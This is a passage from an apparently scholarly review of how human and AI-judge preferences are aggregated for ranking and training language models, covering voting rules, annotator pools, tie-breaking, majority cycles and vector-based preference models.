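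### Counting acceptable answers

*Hidden Consensus* also used human annotators and found a reversal, but it asked them a different question, whether each answer was acceptable. Its 20 participants, all from Malaysia, judged answers to prompts about local subjects such as language, religion and government. Each prompt had three answers: A from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, B from GPT-5-Nano and C from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. Three participants judged the answers to each prompt, and each participant could accept any number of them, from none to all three.

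The researchers then counted the same marks in several ways. One method selects the single answer to each prompt that most participants accepted. Another selects every answer that at least two of the three participants accepted.

| Answer | Prompts won as the single top answer | Prompts where at least two people accepted it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
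| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

A leads B clearly on the first count and trails it slightly on the other two. The paper argues that choosing a single winner makes A look dominant and hides wide support for the alternatives.

Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties. On 44 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers tied for the most acceptances, and the researchers say only that they picked the winner by an arbitrary procedure. If the software chose whichever tied answer came first in the list, A would have gained the most. A's lead over B is only 21 prompts, so the ties could account for all of it. B's lead on the other counts is also tiny, at one prompt and eight acceptances.

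The main finding, that 79.4% of prompts had more than one widely accepted answer, should also be compared with chance. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers independently and at random at that rate, 80.5% of prompts would have had more than one answer accepted by at least two participants, which is almost the same as the observed rate. The fairly high acceptance rate could therefore explain the finding, which doesn't in itself show that participants shared any views about which answers were good.

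The participants' written explanations are better evidence that they had reasons for accepting the runners-up. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the risk to a career. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples cannot show how common such reasoning was.

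Asking annotators whether an answer is acceptable is different from asking which of two answers is better. Suppose two of three annotators slightly prefer A to B and find both acceptable, while the third accepts only B. A wins the pairwise comparison by 2 to 1, but B wins on acceptances by 3 to 2. If the third annotator accepted both and preferred A, the comparison would be unanimous for A, but the acceptances would tie at three each. Neither type of judgement can be derived from the other, so a developer who switches from comparisons to acceptability changes the data as well as the rule.

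The change also affects who influences the result. In 85 of the 321 cases where a participant judged a prompt's answers, they accepted all three, and in six they accepted none. Those 91 sets of marks don't affect which answer gets the most acceptances. If the same people had compared the answers in pairs, with no ties allowed, all of them would have influenced the order, even those with only a faint preference. Counting acceptances therefore gives more weight to people who object to some of the answers.

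*Hidden Consensus* overstates the problem when it describes the usual training process as keeping only the winning answer. A reward model scores every answer, and a close runner-up can score nearly as high as the winner. But training can turn a small lead into a large one, as in the earlier calculations, so the runner-up may almost disappear from the model's output.

### Chatbot rankings from public votes

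Chatbot leaderboards provide comparisons by real people on a much larger scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied voting rules to 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations released in July 2023. The conversations cover 20 models, led by GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. These models are long out of date, but the data still show how much the choice of rule changed a public ranking.

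The rules included Copeland, ranked pairs and a method based on maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen, set so that no other lottery would be expected to beat it when each contest is scored by the difference in votes. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of one, and options in a cycle share the probability. To turn this into a ranking, Lanctot and colleagues removed every option with a positive probability, calculated a new lottery for the rest, and repeated the process until none were left.

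Copeland, ranked pairs and the repeated lotteries agreed on the first six places. Seven of the 20 models changed position between Copeland and the lotteries. Koala-13b rose from tenth to seventh, which moved three other models down one place each. ChatGLM-6b rose from 16th to 14th and moved two others down. These changes reversed only five of the 190 pairs of models, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.95.

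Both moves came from contests that were almost even. Koala-13b tied exactly with WizardLM-13b, the sixth-place model. WizardLM-13b had no losses against the models remaining at that stage, but because of the tie, the lottery gave koala-13b a probability of about 0.3%. That was enough for both models to be removed in the same round, which placed koala-13b directly below WizardLM-13b and ahead of three models with more wins.

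ChatGLM-6b rose because it was in a cycle:

- RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6b by 20 votes.
- ChatGLM-6b beat GPT4All-13b-snoozy by two votes.
- GPT4All-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two votes.

The lottery gave GPT4All-13b-snoozy a probability of 83% and the other two about 8% each. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the vote difference between the other two. GPT4All-13b-snoozy got the highest probability because the vote difference between the other two was the largest of the three.

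This cycle is weak evidence that voters' preferences were cyclic. If one person who voted for ChatGLM-6b over GPT4All-13b-snoozy had chosen the other model, the contest would have been a tie. GPT4All-13b-snoozy won and lost by unusually small margins against all the models near it, probably because few visitors had compared it with them. It beat the last-placed model, LLaMA-13b, by one vote.

Lanctot and colleagues do not count the cycles in the whole dataset, but their published scores and vote differences are enough to calculate the number. Of the 1,140 groups of three models, only four formed a cycle, and all four depended on ChatGLM-6b's two-vote win. If every contest had been a coin flip, about 285 groups would have formed one. There were no cycles among the top 11 models. Different visitors voted on different pairs and asked different questions, which tends to add cycles. Cycles were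 still rare, probably because the models varied greatly in quality and most contests had a clear winner.

All the rules in this comparison choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, which made them more likely to agree. GPT-4 beat every other model, so they all chose it. Lanctot and colleagues left out rules such as Borda and plurality for these data because each vote compared only two models. The small differences between the rankings therefore don't show how much a Borda ranking would have differed.

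Lanctot and colleagues also show that near-copies can distort a leaderboard, much as they can distort a reward model's scores. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When the data include ten copies of B, Elo ratings give A only a 63% chance of beating C, because the many close contests with B pull the ratings together. A company that enters several versions of one model could unintentionally distort the ratings this way.

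Suppose an option and its near-copies form a group that every voter ranks together. Under ranked pairs and maximal lotteries, adding or removing one of the copies doesn't change whether any option outside this group wins. Copeland and Borda lack this protection. This is a good argument for OpenAssistant's choice of ranked pairs, since language models often produce several versions of much the same answer. However, real voters may not always rank similar answers next to each other, and the guarantee doesn't apply when they don't.

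### Larger disagreements between rules

Lanctot and colleagues found larger disagreements when they ranked the AI systems by their scores on each task and treated each task's ranking as a vote. These rankings are complete, so the researchers could include Borda and plurality, but they are not human preferences.

AgentBench ranked 25 language models on eight practical tasks, such as using a database or shopping online. Every rule put GPT-4 first. ChatGLM2 came fifth under Borda, seventh under Copeland and eighth under ranked pairs. Plurality left 23 models tied on zero, because GPT-4 came first on seven tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo on the other.

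Lanctot and colleagues used 54 Atari video games to rank eight AI agents, a human player and a program that pressed buttons at random, and the winner depended on the aggregation rule. The human won under plurality, with the top score in 19 games, compared with 11 for an AI agent called Rainbow. But Rainbow beat each rival in a majority of the games. The human came sixth under Borda and seventh under Copeland.

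The human did extremely well in some games and poorly in many others. Most of the AI agents were variants of one method, and their order changed less from rule to rule. Without the human and the random program, all nine rules put Rainbow first. An unusual answer to a prompt could divide annotators in the same way, if a large minority loved it and most others put it near the bottom. Plurality would rank that answer highly, but Borda and Copeland would not. Comparisons among similar chatbots, or versions of the same model, contain few such cases and may make the choice of rule look less important than it is.

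### Choosing a rule by its consistency

If rules disagree, a developer might prefer the one that gives the most consistent results. To measure consistency, the developer could split the annotators at random into two halves, apply each rule to both, and see how often the halves produce the same winner or ranking. The test doesn't require a right answer, so it works for judgements of taste.

Lanctot and colleagues ran a related test on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. They ranked the players using about 28,000 of the games and checked how well the ranking predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland made the fewest errors, and Borda made significantly more than Elo. But players averaged only about four games each, and some played far more than others. Borda adds up points, so it can favour frequent players over better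 ones. The result might be different where every annotator judges the same outputs.

In Diplomacy, the later games show which ranking was more accurate. For matters of taste, a split-sample test measures only how much a rule's result depends on which people the developer happened to ask. Suppose some of a large population rank the outputs A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. As long as the first group has between half and two-thirds of the population, majority rule picks A and Borda picks B. The table gives the chance that two random groups of 101 people produce the same winner:

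| Share who rank the outputs A, B, C | Majority rule | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 85% |
| 52% | 55% | over 99% |

With a 60% share, majority rule is more consistent, because A's lead over B is safe and Borda's result is closer to changing. With 52%, Borda is far more consistent, because the majority for A is narrow. The arguments for letting the majority decide and for choosing the output that fewer people rank last are the same in both rows, but a developer who always picked the more consistent rule would choose A in the first and B in the second, because eight people in every hundred had changed their ranking.

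The test is less useful with small groups. With five people in each half and a 60% share, the two halves agree 57% of the time under majority rule and 55% under Borda, so the developer would need many prompts to tell the rules apart. With very large groups, the halves agree almost every time under either rule, even though majority rule picks A and Borda picks B. A rule that always chose the first output on the list would produce 100% agreement at any group size.

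## How the number, pay and background of annotators change the result

Random halves of one annotator pool differ only by chance, but pools that a developer recruits separately may also differ in training, pay, age or culture. These differences affect how far evidence from elections applies to human feedback, because annotators work under very different conditions from voters.

### Electorates and annotation projects

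| | Electorate | Annotation project |
|---|---|---|
| People per item | Thousands or more | Usually one to five |
| Overlap | Everyone considers the same candidates | Each person sees a small part of the data |
| Instructions | None about what to value | Often a list of criteria |
| Pay | None | By the task or hour, except for volunteers |
| Stake in the outcome | Voters live with the result | Annotators may never use the model |
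| Who takes part | Any eligible citizen who chooses to vote | People the developer recruits and screens |

The election surveys that Barbaro and Kurella used had about 1,730 respondents each, all rating the same parties. MultiPref had 227 annotators, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, so each made about 184 judgements. But any two of them judged only 2.4 of the same pairs on average, too few to tell whether they have similar preferences. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

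A study can hire more annotators without having more of them judge each item. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected judgements of 28 AI models from 23,404 people, more than voted in any of the APA elections. The participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for online research and employs all three authors. Each participant talked to two models at once about a topic of their choice, so they did not judge a common set of answers.

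A survey by researchers at Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), came much closer to an election, with about 5,000 people judging the responses to each prompt. Each of the 15,000 participants, from five countries, saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose their favourite of four responses to each. Because the survey recorded only first choices, a researcher can apply plurality to the answers but cannot look for cycles or calculate a Borda count.

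Instructions could make cycles more or less common. MultiPref's annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, as well as giving an overall preference. Judging responses on the same criteria may make people's rankings more alike, but weighing three criteria can also produce cycles within one person's preferences.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

In the preprint *Whose Gold?*, independent researcher Jha examines how much a developer's choice of annotators matters. In MultiPref, an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Jha first looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, often because one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about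 265 pairs.

MT-Bench gave a similar result when its authors and the experts they had recruited judged the same comparisons. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous within itself, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%, or about 21.

These reversals don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose all four judges come from a single population in which, for every pair of answers, 82% of people prefer the same one and there are no ties. If the judges are randomly split into two groups of two, and the judges within each group agree, the groups will still prefer opposite answers about 9% of the time. Any two people in this population disagree on about 30% of pairs, close to the 27% among the contractors who worked on InstructGPT.

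To separate the effect of expertise from chance, a researcher could regroup the four judges into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and count the reversals again. If the mixed pairs named opposite winners just as often, expertise would not explain the reversals. Jha does not report this comparison, but it would need no new data because MultiPref keeps the individual judgements.

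The models' win rates are better evidence of a real difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the judgements were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of one point at most. But each annotator judged many pairs, so the judgements are not fully independent, and a few people with unusual tastes could account for some of the shift. Expertise therefore probably has a small effect on the win rates.

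Despite these shifts, both groups ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, and the same was true of the six models in MT-Bench. When Jha resampled the items, the 95% interval for Kendall's tau was 0.87 to 1 for MultiPref and 0.73 to 1 for MT-Bench.

### Tie-breaking as an aggregation rule

Two judges form a majority only when they agree. MultiPref's two experts disagreed on half the pairs, so the "expert majority" for that half depends on a tie-breaking rule.

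Suppose one expert chooses answer A and the other chooses B, while one crowdworker chooses B and the other calls a tie. The table shows what each of Jha's five rules makes of these four judgements, and how the rule affects the whole dataset:

| Rule when two judges differ | Experts' label | Crowd's label | Opposite winners in the dataset | Models that change place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A, otherwise B | A | B | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
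| Call it a tie | Tie | Tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B, otherwise a tie | B | B | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A, otherwise a tie | A | Tie | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Drop the pair | None | None | 9.2% of 2,885 pairs | 0 of 6 |

The same four judgements can therefore show experts and crowdworkers in conflict, in agreement on B, or without a preference. Across the dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%. The 2.5% rate counts every split as a tie, and the 9.2% rate drops split pairs. Both rates describe the same 265 or so pairs, because under either rule two groups can name opposite winners only when both are unanimous, and they differ only in the total number of pairs used. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because dropping split pairs removes the harder ones, but someone who thinks a split between two experts shows no clear preference could reasonably use 2.5%.

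One rule, which chooses A if either judge chose it and B only if both did, changed the places of four of the six models and lowered Kendall's tau between the two groups' rankings to 0.47. Judges preferred B 1.78 times as often as A, and Jha attributes the result to this imbalance because the mirror-image rule left the ranking unchanged. Jha included the rule only as a test, but a programmer could easily introduce something similar accidentally by letting software pick the first of two tied labels.

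Another of Jha's results may depend on the aggregation rule. Experts and crowdworkers reportedly disagreed about as often when the two models were close in quality (48%) as when they were far apart (51%). These rates average about 50%, which matches the disagreement rate under the rule that disrupted the ranking but not under any of the other four, so they may reflect the rule more than the annotators.

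Adding a third judge makes an evenly split vote less likely but still possible, since one judge can choose A, another B and the third a tie. A developer can avoid tie-breaking by fitting the reward model to every individual judgement. *ResponseRank* instead picks one of each pair's four judgements at random for training, to imitate a typical dataset with one label per pair.

### Whether a longer leaderboard would change

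Six models are few, and one of them was 11.1 points away from its nearest neighbour. Jha therefore estimated how often a change of annotators would alter a longer leaderboard. Two neighbouring models change places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. The published probabilities match the formula

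$$\Pr(\text{any change}) = 1 - \left[\Phi\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right)\right]^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of models, $g$ is the gap between neighbours in percentage points, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The part in brackets is the chance that one neighbouring pair keeps its order. Jha spread the models evenly over the 20 points between the best and worst of the original six. Six models are then 4.0 points apart, and the chance of any change is 28%. Ten models are 2.2 points apart, and the chance rises to 86%. For 20 models it is above 99.9%.

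The formula assumes that the shifts are normally distributed and independent, and it uses an estimate of their size based on only six models. It treats neighbouring pairs as independent even when they share a model, which makes the result slightly too low. Uneven spacing would raise the probability because close pairs swap easily. A longer leaderboard may cover a wider range of quality, which would lower the probability.

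Jha supports the formula by noting that the expert and crowd rankings differed in 28% of resamples of the real data, the same as the formula's figure for six models. But the formula's figure assumes evenly spaced models, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With these gaps, the formula gives about 61%, and the closest pair alone has a 38% chance of swapping. The match is therefore a coincidence and doesn't validate the estimate for ten models. The resampling also reuses the same annotators' judgements, so it cannot show what a new group of experts would do.

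Even if 86% is correct, the changes would usually be small. Under the same assumptions, about two of the 45 pairs among ten models would reverse on average, giving a Kendall's tau of about 0.90. The leading model would lose first place roughly one time in five. Losing first place matters to the company that makes the model, but a reader who wants to know which models are good would learn much the same from either ranking.

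### From leaderboards to reward models

A leaderboard averages over thousands of items, so reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. A reward model learns from the label on each item, so a stable average protects it less from these reversals. Jha also makes this inference, but nobody appears to have tested it by training separate reward models on the labels from MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers.

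Suppose model X writes brief answers, model Y writes detailed ones, and annotators compare them on 50 technical prompts and 50 casual ones. Experts choose Y on every technical prompt and X on every casual one, and crowdworkers do the opposite. Each group gives each model 50 wins, so the leaderboard is the same. But a reward model trained on the experts' labels would favor detailed answers to technical prompts, while one trained on the crowdworkers' labels would favor brief answers to them.

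Random reversals would do less harm than systematic ones. They would mainly weaken the preferences a reward model learns, because the model also averages over similar prompts. The size of the risk depends on whether experts and crowdworkers disagree about particular kinds of answer, which overall reversal rates do not measure.

Jha also tested the use of item-level labels to measure how often an AI judge agrees with people. Three language models agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. The same judge can therefore look more or less accurate depending on whether the researcher hired crowd workers or experts.

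The closest direct test of how annotators affect training is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate, on five-point scales, AI responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses, and each response had 3.1 raters on average. They then trained versions of seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

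Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini scored the models and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. These results suggest that changing the annotators can change the trained model, although they concern ratings of single responses.

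The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings had a larger effect than the raters' gender:

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score (points) |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each response | 22.9 |
| Majority rating for each response | 15.8 |
| First person's rating only | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Some of these gaps probably come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 of 1,761. But averaging also leaves just one rating per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority vote did little better than using one person's ratings. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, so here too the "majority" may depend on how the researcher breaks ties. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers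 should preserve disagreement. They show that this made the models less toxic, which is a different goal from representing the raters accurately.

### Pay, volunteers and the form of the question

No study appears to have varied annotators' pay and measured the effect on rankings or cycles. Research on pay has concentrated on accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment on Prolific in which each worker received a base payment for nine comparisons. Two were "golden questions" with answers the researchers considered almost certain. Workers who got both right earned a bonus, which someone clicking at random would earn a quarter of the time.

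A bonus like this rewards attention, which should reduce slips and the false cycles they cause. But it could also hide real disagreement if developers used questions of taste as golden questions, because workers would earn more by guessing the expected answer than by giving their own.

Two studies, one of paid participants and one of volunteers, put the same model first. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, analysed 37,109 votes on 23 models from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, whose visitors vote without pay. The maximal lottery for all the votes gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of one. Petrova and colleagues' paid participants also put it first, with a 95.6% probability that it was the best of the 28 models they judged. The two studies used different prompts, sets of models and aggregation rules, so their agreement supports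 this model's high ranking but does not test whether pay changes the result.

Changing the form of the question can change the result even when the answers being judged stay the same. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale and separately had the same answers compared in pairs. The ratings and the comparisons implied different preferences for 58% of pairs, against the 67% expected from choosing at random among "first", "second" and "equal".

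The 58% figure overstates the effect of the question because it includes cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and because people disagree even when they answer the same question. In direct comparisons, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting cases where just one side called a tie as half an agreement.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of several answers from a language model. When people judged by comparison, selecting with the comparison-trained reward model raised the language model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the ratings-trained one. That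 one-point difference could be chance, but the comparison-trained model no longer had a large advantage.

### Age, politics, language and culture

Petrova and colleagues found that model rankings differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

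Participants chose their own topics, so age may have affected the rankings through the questions people asked as well as their taste in answers. Many of the lower-ranked models also had scores too close to separate statistically, and a small change in score can move such a model several places. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports the opposite result for a narrower quality, persuasiveness. Political, age and gender groups all ranked the models in nearly the same order as the annotators as a whole, although agreement declined with age. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each group's judgements also count towards the overall ranking.

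Khalaf and colleagues looked for pairs of LMArena models on which speakers of different languages had opposite majorities. They report "reversal rates" of 42–47% for the five most contested pairs. These rates are less dramatic than they sound, because they depend on which languages were on each side and how many votes each language had, but not on the size of any majority. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, the majority of the 54 English votes went one way, and the majorities in Chinese, Polish and Russian went the other. Those three languages had 32 votes in total, only five of them Chinese. If opinion were evenly divided in every language, English would still end up alone on one side an eighth of the time, so chance could produce such splits among the 253 possible pairs of the 23 models.

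Their other test is more convincing. They used 80% of the votes to find a lottery over models that maximised the win rate in the language group where it did worst, then checked it on the remaining 20%. The lottery also improved the worst group's result on those votes, which would be unlikely if the differences between languages were only noise. As with age, different prompts may explain part of the effect.

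A diverse pool of annotators can reveal differences only if the outputs differ in ways people care about. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four ordinary responses from each of 21 models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with different values raised the share to 60%. Studies that compare demographic groups using ordinary outputs may therefore understate how much the groups disagree.

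Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistently they scored similar prompts. People in the same group also often disagree with each other. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, so a developer who balances a pool by gender still has to combine conflicting judgements from people of the same gender.

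### Disagreement between groups and majority cycles

These findings all concern disagreement, and none of the studies reports how often majority cycles occur among experts, crowdworkers or any demographic group. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example of Spanish speakers whose preferences form a cycle. In their real votes, no model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top of the leaderboard.

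Combining two groups can create a cycle that neither has alone. Suppose three experts and three crowdworkers rank the same outputs:

| Group | Rankings | Majority order |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | A, B, C; A, B, C; C, A, B | A, B, C |
| Crowdworkers | B, C, A; B, C, A; C, A, B | B, C, A |

Neither group has a cycle, but together the six people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 4 to 2. Conversely, two groups with cycles in opposite directions may have no cycle when combined. A low cycle rate among professionals, such as *TASTE*'s designers, therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in a pool that mixes professionals with ordinary users.

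Strong cultural disagreement does not necessarily produce cycles. For each prompt in their survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote a balanced response and one response for each end of a scale of values, such as traditional to secular. If people judge responses only by how close they are to their own position on that scale, the three cannot form a majority cycle. Participants in every country preferred widely different values, but their average scores clustered around the middle. Asking the same people to rank all the responses would show whether they judge along one scale.

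## Indirect evidence from AI judges and from models built to represent cycles

No one seems to have counted majority cycles in people's preferences for text, so papers that propose training methods for cyclic preferences rely on other evidence. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe human preferences as often cyclic and cite Tversky's gambles among their sources. However, only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity survived reanalysis. In an appendix, they call cycles in preferences for AI outputs a hypothesis and illustrate it with the board game Stratego, in which the marshal beats the miner, the miner defuses the mine and the mine destroys the marshal.

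Two indirect kinds of evidence also come up often: cycles in the choices of AI judges, and reward models that predict preferences better when they can represent cycles. An AI judge is a single system, so a cycle in its choices resembles a cycle in one person's preferences rather than a majority cycle, and the judge may have biases that people lack. Its cycles still matter in their own right because developers use AI judges in place of people to rank and train models.

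### Cycles in AI judges' comparisons

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks language models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three language models. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because AI judges often favour an answer for its position. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences formed a cycle:

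| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All three clearly different in quality | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

The judge compares each pair separately, so the relevant chance rate is the 25% of cycles that coin flips would produce. GPT-4-Turbo's rate is far below that, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's is close to it. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo cannot tell the answers apart and relies on biases such as position. If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging both orders gives an even split, and tiny differences then decide the result much as a coin flip would. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were closely matched, as expected, although each row covers only one set of three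 models.

Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences across 20 models removed the cycles, leaving none in any of the 1,140 groups of three. The models' ranking still changed with the choice of baseline.

This can happen even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose it ranks three models' answers in the order A, B, C on 60% of prompts and B, C, A on the rest, like the five annotators in the earlier example. With C as the baseline, B wins every comparison and A wins 60%, so B comes first. With B as the baseline, A wins 60% and comes first. There is no cycle on any prompt or in the overall majorities. A ranking that depends on the baseline is therefore not evidence of cycles, though it is a reason to choose the aggregation rule carefully.

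Xu and colleagues' remedy is to compare every pair of models and fit Bradley–Terry scores. This raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs among the 20 models were ordered differently from Chatbot Arena's ranking, down from 17. Some of this small gain may come from using more data, since each model now faces 19 opponents. The fitted scores, which follow the Borda order, no longer depend on one baseline, but they still cannot represent a cycle.

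### Random error or several orderings?

Newer judges also produce cycles. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare every pair among four answers to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. GPT-5.2's judgments contained at least one cycle on 5.0% of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2's on 8.2%. Random choices would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes of the six comparisons are consistent with a ranking. Four answers contain four groups of three, at most two of which can be cyclic, so GPT-5.2's rate amounts to roughly 1–3% of groups of three.

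*Voting with the Graph* treats these cycles mainly as random measurement error. It looks for a ranking that contradicts few of the judge's choices, discards the choices that contradict it, and scores each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. This approximates the Kemeny rule. A Qwen3-14B model trained on these scores reached 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 52.0 using Elo ratings and 48.4 using the standard pairwise method. The reported error on each figure is about one point, so the lead over Elo could be chance. Even a clear improvement would not prove that the discarded choices were random, since dropping a genuine but unimportant cycle could help training just as much.

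Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight language models to choose between every pair of 50 items repeatedly, using four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation. The models picked the funnier of two jokes and decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. They also did two tasks with right answers, picking the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life.

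They tested strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, this condition requires

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } C) \ge \max\{\Pr(A \text{ over } B),\ \Pr(B \text{ over } C)\}$$

Bradley–Terry satisfies it, as does any other model that gives each item a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution. Chawla and colleagues rejected this explanation for nearly every combination of language model and task. The inconsistencies remained significant when they looked at one prompt wording and one order at a time, so wording and position bias cannot fully explain them.

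A judge can fail this test without having a cycle. One that chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 55% fails, although its usual choices follow the order A, B, C. A single ordering with less regular noise can also produce a failure, as in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example of a person who has a consistent ranking but slips most often between their first and last options. Some violations, however, are real cycles in the choice frequencies. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from 19,600 possible groups of three, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are.

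Their explanation is that a language model switches between several consistent orderings, like the annotator whose priorities changed from one choice to the next. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to estimate how many orderings each language model used. On the car dilemmas, the estimate was one for Gemma 4 31B, nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and about 2.6 for data from people. In eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fit used only one ordering, so the mixture does not explain the inconsistencies there. On the sizes of US cities, the estimate for OLMo 3 7B was nearly five orderings. Because each city has an actual population, those orderings look more like different patterns of error than different values.

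The two papers mostly measure different things. *Voting with the Graph* counts cycles in judgements of answer quality, while Chawla and colleagues examine how often a model makes each choice over many repeats, using different models and unrelated tasks. A count of cycles could hardly settle their disagreement, because the rate can be similar whether or not a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge that chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 55% would produce a cycle in 25% of single rounds. If it followed the formula, it would choose A over C 69% of the time and still produce a cycle in 22% of rounds.

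The two papers conflict over one assumption. *Voting with the Graph* justifies its method partly by the Mallows model, which assumes one true order and independent errors, but Chawla and colleagues found that explanations of this type failed on their tasks. To test whether they also fail for answer quality, a researcher could have a judge compare the same answers many times and see which cycles recur, as Butler and Pogrebna did with their students.

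### How a model can represent a cycle

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* replaces a reward model's single score, which cannot represent a cycle, with a vector, a list of several numbers. In the simplest version of its General Preference Model, output A has two coordinates, $(a_1, a_2)$, output B has $(b_1, b_2)$, and the score for A over B is

$$s(A, B) = a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$$

The same logistic formula turns this score into a probability. The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping A and B reverses its sign. If the model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, it therefore gives B a 30% chance of beating A.

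Suppose the model places three outputs at equal distances around a circle:

| Output | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

For A over B, the score is $1 \times 0.866 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.866$. The score for B over C is $0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866$, and the score for C over A is $0 + 0.866 = 0.866$. Each output has a 70% chance of beating the next one around the circle, so the preferences form a cycle. Multiplying the scores by a constant makes the preferences stronger or weaker.

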